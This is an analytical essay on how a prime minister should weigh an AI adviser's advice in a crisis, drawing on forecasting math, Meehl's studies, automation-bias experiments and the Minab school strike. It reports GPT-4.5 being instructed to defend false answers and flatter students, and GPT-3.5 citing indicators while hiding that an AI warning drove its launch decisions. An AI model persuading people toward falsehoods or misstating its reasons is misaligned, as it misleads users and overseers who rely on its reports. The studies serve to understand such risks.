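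This dispute matters little when the question is familiar. Parents are right to trust a thermometer over their own hands, even though it has no understanding of fever. Understanding becomes important when conditions change, because someone who knows why a rule works has a better chance of noticing when it has stopped working. We need experiments to find out whether a given model can do this, since a definition of expertise can't settle it.

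Raz's theory also justifies people in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate, as Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. That condition is hard to meet in a novel crisis. The adviser might have better judgment than everyone else in the room, but the prime minister may have no way to find out in time.

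### How much weight to give each estimate

Suppose the prime minister needs to know how many days the neighbour would take to prepare an attack. The general estimates ten and the AI adviser five. Assume that both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many cases, and that their errors are unrelated. A source's error variance is the average of its squared errors. If the general is typically wrong by about two days and the adviser by about one, their variances are 4 and 1.

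If she gives the adviser's estimate a weight of w and the general's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is

w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_H²

where σ_A² is the AI's variance and σ_H² the human's. This is smallest when

w = σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_A²)

which here is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. Her best estimate is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 days, and its variance is 0.8. If she simply adopted the adviser's figure, the variance would be 1. Weighing is better, but only if she gets the weights roughly right. If she split the difference, the variance would be 1.25, and she would have done better to let the adviser's figure replace the general's. In this example, weighing beats replacement only if the adviser gets more than 60% of the weight. So people who tend to overrate their own judgment may be better off following Raz's advice.

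Now suppose that the crisis is novel. She thinks it equally likely that the adviser is as accurate as ever, with a variance of 1, and that it is much less accurate, with a variance of 16. The average variance is 8.5, which reduces the adviser's weight to 4 / 12.5 = 0.32. If she kept the old weight of 0.80, the combined estimate would have a variance of 5.6, and she would do better to use the general's estimate alone.

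But the general has never seen such a crisis either. If his variance rises from 4 to 9, the adviser's weight goes back up to 9 / 17.5, or about 0.51.

| Situation | General's variance | Adviser's variance | Adviser's weight | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar crisis | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 6.0 days |
| Novelty hurts only the adviser | 4 | 8.5 | 0.32 | 8.4 days |
| Novelty hurts both | 9 | 8.5 | 0.51 | 7.4 days |

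The weight depends only on the ratio between the two variances, so novelty weakens the case for deference only if it increases the adviser's variance proportionally more than the human's. People who say that nobody should trust a machine in an unprecedented situation often consider only the machine's variance. A high weight also doesn't mean that the advice is good. When novelty increases both variances, the best estimate has a variance of about 4.4, more than five times what it was in the familiar crisis, which is a reason to choose a plan that would work whether the neighbour needs five days or ten.

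The general and the adviser may also make the same mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same intelligence reports. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight for the adviser is

w = (σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_A) / (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A)

In the familiar crisis, a correlation of 0.25 between the adviser's errors and the general's raises the adviser's weight from 0.80 to 0.875, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1. At that point the general's estimate adds nothing, so weighing the two estimates gives the same answer as replacing the general's with the adviser's. Much of the disagreement between Zagzebski and her critics is therefore about whether the less accurate person knows something the authority doesn't.

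Nobody can measure these variances for a crisis without precedent, so the prime minister can't calculate the right weight. She can still ask what is new about the situation and whose accuracy that is likely to reduce more. A new type of satellite weapon might confuse the adviser and the general equally, but a change of commanders last week that nobody has told the adviser about would reduce the adviser's accuracy more.

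### Clinicians, formulas and the broken leg

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s. In 1954, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared how well skilled people and statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas consistently did better, and *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts that many clinicians disbelieved the finding.

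*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later meta-analysis of 136 studies, supported Meehl's conclusion. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and clinicians clearly did better in only eight studies. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which counts against the view that meeting people face to face gives human judgment its edge.

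Formulas don't always predict more accurately than experts. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists predicted which of their patients would stop injuring themselves. They were right 63% of the time and a machine-learning model 67%, a difference too small to show that either was more accurate. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model's did not improve its accuracy. The therapists were no more accurate when they felt confident, and there was no sign that they improved as they treated more patients.

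Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

A clinician can easily see exceptions like the broken leg where there are none. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. In 20 of the 100 cases it gets wrong, a visible fact like the broken leg shows the mistake, and a clinician who overrules the formula only in those cases will get 920 right. But suppose she also thinks she sees such a fact in 60 other cases, where the formula is about as accurate as usual. Overruling it there corrects about 5 mistakes and spoils about 55 correct predictions, so she gets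 about 870 right, fewer than the formula alone.

Real people seem to behave like this clinician. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians allowed to overrule a formula did so too often, and made more wrong changes than right ones. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li later studied 15 companies that gave managers test results for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation had workers who left sooner.

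If a formula is right nine times out of ten, a new fact makes it more likely wrong than right only if that fact is more than nine times as common when the formula is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets that standard. Suppose the general feels uneasy in 60% of the cases where the formula is wrong and 30% of the cases where it is right. His unease then raises the chance that the formula is wrong only from 10% to about 18%. That isn't enough to reverse a prediction, but it may be enough to change a decision if an error would mean war and a safer option is available.

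These studies are weaker evidence for trusting a language model than they may seem. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the mechanical method as a formal, objective procedure, such as an equation. A language model is more like the clinician because its answers vary. A novel crisis also offers no similar cases from which to build an equation. The prime minister could get some of an equation's consistency by asking the adviser twenty times and looking at the spread of answers, but this wouldn't supply the missing cases.

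### Who would notice the rare fact?

Unlike Meehl's formula, a language model can use the fact about the broken leg if someone mentions it, because it accepts any fact that people can put into words. So in a crisis, the prime minister and her staff need to ask who would learn such a fact and who would see that it matters.

People are more likely to know facts that have not yet been recorded. The general may hear from a colleague that the neighbour's defence minister has just been taken to hospital, which the adviser will know only if someone tells it. The adviser is better at finding facts buried in a large record, such as the local newspaper's report of the ground-station fire. It might also connect facts that different departments hold, if they are willing to share them with it.

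Recognizing that a fact matters is harder to assign to either side. In 1962, McCone and the analysts who disagreed with him knew about the same anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba, and a model could have reached his conclusion or theirs.

When someone wants to overrule the adviser, the prime minister can therefore give it the new fact and ask again, as Lange suggests. She should describe the fact neutrally, so the adviser doesn't merely agree with her. If it changes its recommendation, it had probably missed something. If it doesn't, its reply may show why the fact matters less than the general thinks. This won't work if the general can't say what is bothering him. But if she has an hour, his unease is still a reason to spend it looking for the cause.

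### Advisers who make the same mistakes

A cautious prime minister might consult several AI systems. If N equally accurate advisers have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.3. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among people. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent advisers and a hundred are worth 4.8.

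The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured the difference between each forecast and what happened, so bad luck counts as a shared error. If three models all make a reasonable forecast of 10% for an event and it happens, all three miss by 90 points. The figure for people comes from other research, so it may not be directly comparable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. This makes it risky to have one leading model check another. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, they tended to accept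 wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

Copies of the same model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which ten copies of one model traded, and calculates that they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

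*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 AI agents build portfolios by different methods, and warns that shared errors could turn them into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from different developers, along with programs that calculate their answers without a language model. The general can provide some of the same protection, but only if he forms his view before he reads the adviser's.

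The problem grows if the neighbour's government consults the same model. Suppose a war will start only if both governments misjudge each other, and each adviser has a 10% chance of causing its government to do so. Both governments will misjudge 1% of the time if the advisers' errors are independent, but 10% of the time if the advisers always err together. For example, a model that overestimates how readily governments back down could lead each side to stand firm in the expectation that the other will yield.

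A shared adviser could also help the two governments coordinate. If it recommends that both wait twelve hours, neither has to fear that the other will act hastily. But the neighbour's officers could then use their own copy to work out what the prime minister is likely to do, and the more predictably she defers to the adviser, the easier she is to exploit. A record of accurate forecasts doesn't rule this out, even one that matches the superforecasters', because nobody in those tournaments was shaping events to defeat the forecaster.

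### Disputed values and responsibility

Raz thought people should follow an authority only if it would do better than they would and the matter also met a further condition. The philosopher Mark McBride (2011) quotes that condition, which limits authority to matters on which "it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself". Most people would rather have a correct medical diagnosis than one they reached themselves. They may prefer to decide for themselves whom to marry, or how many soldiers' lives an island is worth.

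A recommendation usually contains a judgment of this second sort without stating it. In the earlier example, waiting was the better choice only if war was more than about eight times as bad as humiliation. If the prime minister simply accepts the adviser's recommendation to wait, she also accepts that war is that much worse, and her ministers may disagree. She can avoid this by asking for the risks of each option separately from the recommendation. She could then defer quite heavily to the adviser on the risks while her cabinet argues about how bad each outcome would be.

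She will also have to answer for the result. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026), a paper on education, points out that AI systems now do the work of experts without being subject to the institutions that hold human experts to account. A general can lose his command for giving reckless advice, but nothing comparable can happen to a model. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* suggests, in a discussion of research, that an AI's developer might share the blame, but argues that handing work to an AI doesn't reduce a researcher's responsibility for mistakes.

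Being responsible for a decision is not in itself a reason to defer less. A surgeon is responsible for an operation and should still trust the laboratory's blood test over a guess. But the surgeon can explain that trust, because anyone can inspect the laboratory's record. The prime minister could give parliament a similar explanation if her government had tested the adviser and its own staff on the same exercises beforehand and kept the scores. Without those scores, she could say only that the adviser had done well at other things.

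## How people use AI advice under pressure

Even with test scores showing how much weight her adviser deserves, the prime minister might give it too much or too little in a crisis. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and so accepting its errors. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment, despite evidence that the machine does better.

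Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. The army usually relied on the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the *Vincennes* as an example of the opposite mistake. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified an airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

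Automation bias seems to be stronger when a machine has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people accepted more errors from an aid that was always highly accurate than from one whose accuracy varied. People often become averse to a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is normally reliable. They also tend to ignore advice when they are confident in themselves and take it when they are unsure.

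### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, the person then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had finished its testing, and whether the advice was right.

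People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, those who knew a moderate amount 25%, and those who knew the most 16%. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

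But these figures mix good changes with bad ones, since changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. To study the mistakes themselves, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill in practice. The cadets' training may explain this gap, but they also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

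Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, which would make aversion by far the more common mistake. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who correctly kept that answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The 702 civilians played five easier rounds each, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round, so they should have received advice about 1,560 times in total, close to the 1,592 cases in the analysis.

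### Petrov's alarm, replayed

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts a famous case of a person overruling a machine. In 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported five American missiles. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch". Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership to an attack, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

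In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and had a minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. Two of the three groups also saw an AI's estimate of the risk. In the first four crises, the AI was reliable for one group and made one obvious mistake for the other. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended striking first.

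In the group whose AI had always been reliable, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail. These percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so a few different decisions would have substantially changed these rates. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, who might have been just as persuasive.

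An adviser that has been right four times deserves some trust, but this one based its estimate on the same 25 indicators that the participants could read, so it had no additional evidence to justify the alarm. One visible failure apparently made people look at the indicators again. The alarm in this test was false, but if it had been real, the same distrust would have been algorithm aversion.

The thesis also put two old language models in the human's place, with ten runs in each condition. Neither model launched without an AI's warning. With a warning from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 gave the indicators as its reason and did not mention the warning. Having one model check another may therefore reproduce the problem, and the checker's explanation may hide it.

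### Advisers that argue

In these experiments the machine only gave an opinion, but a language model can also argue for its opinion and answer objections. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to say false things.

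Their third experiment had 420 students. The model first advised each student on four questions, and was either right every time or wrong every time. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, the model argued against the student's correct answer, which students were on average 95% confident about. For comparison, some students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table gives the share of students who abandoned their correct answer.

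| Form of advice | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the students did not learn whom to trust. The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. With feedback, they became much warier of the bad adviser, but those who had seen the good adviser be right four times were the easiest to mislead on the fifth question. The Petrov-style experiment found the same weakness. A prime minister who has tested her adviser thoroughly has good reason to trust it, but she is also the person most likely to follow its advice on the rare occasion it is wrong. An opponent who could tamper with the adviser's sources might therefore do best to wait until the day of the attack.

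In the first experiment, 61% of students who were unsure of their first answer adopted the answer of an adviser they had just seen fail four times. In the fourth, students followed GPT-4.5's advice 83% of the time and advice from other participants 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The students had nothing at stake, and GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade them, so an ordinary adviser would probably mislead people less often.

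In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people a model's predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain sum. Some also saw a written explanation, which made them follow the prediction more often whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy did not change.

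The evidence on time pressure is thinner. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers about three and a half percentage points more often, but those rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as varying the time. None of the experiments with language models changed the time limit alone, and none lasted for days or deprived anyone of sleep.

### When a human and a machine do worse together

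In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether humans and AI correct each other's mistakes by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the differences in units of standard deviation so that results from different tasks could be compared.

Humans with AI did better than humans alone, by 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was concentrated in decisions between fixed options, where it averaged 0.27. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination outperformed the better of the two by 0.19, though there were too few such results to rule out chance.

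Whether combining humans and AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. Adding the AI to humans who were better alone produced a gain of 0.46 over the humans, while adding humans to an AI that was better alone produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI, whereas people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places, as Meehl's clinicians did.

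Most of these experiments predate today's language models, and nearly all gave the human the final say. Their tasks also had correct answers, so the researchers could measure whether the people or the AI did better. The prime minister has no such way to check whether she judges a satellite crisis better than her AI adviser, as people did with the birds, or worse, as they did with the hotel reviews. The results do favour asking the adviser to draft options over asking it to choose one.

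### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are close. The physical evidence suggests that the United States was responsible. Just Security reports that video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door that day, that images of fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and that no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. The building had plainly become a school. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) reviewed show public entrances, a painted sports field, and pink and blue walls.

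The Pentagon began an inquiry in March and had not released the results by 26 November, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed sources. They give three explanations.

The best supported explanation is outdated intelligence. According to The New York Times, Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was lost between systems that did not exchange data.

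Another explanation is that officials ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

The third is over-reliance on AI, in this case Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence, and can suggest targets and ways to strike them. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a strongly partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report that cited officials involved in the inquiry. Staff reportedly used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours, and some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but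 it did not flag the school.

Some sources reject this last explanation. In March, former military officials told Albergotti (2026) that the base had probably been on a target list that people compiled over many years (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts could be true if people listed the site and Maven later recommended it from that list.

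Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says it summarised documents. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

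If Bloomberg's sources are right, people in the Minab case took the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, which is a kind of automation bias that the aircraft experiments did not measure. If CNN's sources are right, people ignored warnings, which is closer to aversion or haste. The two accounts may concern different software.

Neither account supports the argument that machines fail in war because they lack tacit knowledge. The missing fact was public, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. No person or program had both the job of looking and enough time to do it. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a proper check takes half an hour, 63 people could check a thousand targets in one eight-hour shift. Bloomberg reports that staff cuts ordered by Pete Hegseth,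 the US defence secretary, had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the site.

### Four precautions and what they cost

The quickest precaution is for the prime minister and the general to write down their own estimates before seeing the adviser's. This might take ten minutes of the twelve hours. It keeps them from repeating the adviser's errors, and weighing two estimates gains little if both contain the same errors. The experimental support is indirect. Jones and colleagues found that students who were surer of their first answer were harder to sway. But everyone in those experiments and in the aircraft experiments answered before hearing any advice, so none of the experiments compared people who answered first with people who saw the advice first. A written estimate could also make the general more stubborn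 when the adviser is right.

She could also ask the adviser for objections to her plan without asking for its verdict. Vaccaro and colleagues' results for creative tasks are mildly encouraging, and the table above suggests that a long argument for a verdict is riskier than a short statement of one. But objections can mislead too. When students were unsure, GPT-4.5 was about as persuasive defending a false answer as a true one. The prime minister should probably ask for objections that someone can check, such as "the ground station may have burned down", and give less weight to those that only sound clever. Checking an objection may take a phone call or half a day, so she would have to choose which ones matter.

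Rehearsal has the most direct evidence. In the Petrov-style experiment, a single failure during practice cut launches to about the level of the group without AI. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they got feedback. An exercise should therefore include a confident false alarm and reveal the answer afterwards. It should also include a surprising alarm that is correct, or staff may learn to ignore the machine. Rehearsal takes days of ministers' time, but in a quiet year rather than during the crisis. But the people who write the exercise decide what counts as the right answer, and their answer may be wrong in a crisis without precedent.

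Keeping independent advisers costs the most, because a government has to pay them even through years without a crisis. Consulting them may also take an hour when time is short. Minab suggests how much harm can follow when they are absent, but one disaster can't show how many others such a team would prevent. The advisers also need independent sources. A second analyst who consulted the same outdated database would have approved the same target, and so might a second AI model. The general is useful if he can telephone someone at the border who has seen something the adviser has not.

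### What "a human decides" can mean

Governments often answer worries about military AI by promising that a human will decide. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

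Neither formula requires that the human be able to check the advice. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. An officer who approves everything lets all 20 through. One who has a few seconds for each target and catches a tenth of the errors lets 18 through, and one who has enough time and separate information to catch four-fifths lets 4 through. A human decides in all three cases. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision at Minab, and Amodei said that humans make the final decision in such cases generally. Even if they are right, that is very little evidence about whether anyone could have noticed the school.

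A promise of human control would mean more if governments measured how well that control works. They could plant known errors in exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. They could also record how often reviewers overrule the machine and whether they were right to. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, regardless of whether a human or a machine decides.

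Human control has some value even without such checks. A person is accountable for the decision and can refuse an order that no evidence would justify. The prime minister is also better placed than an officer with a thousand targets, because she has one decision to make and twelve hours to make it. In that time her staff can find out whether a ground station burned or whether the neighbour's army has cancelled leave, but not how the neighbour's officers will interpret twelve hours of public silence. She can only choose whose guess about that to rely on, or look for a plan that would still be tolerable if the guess were wrong.
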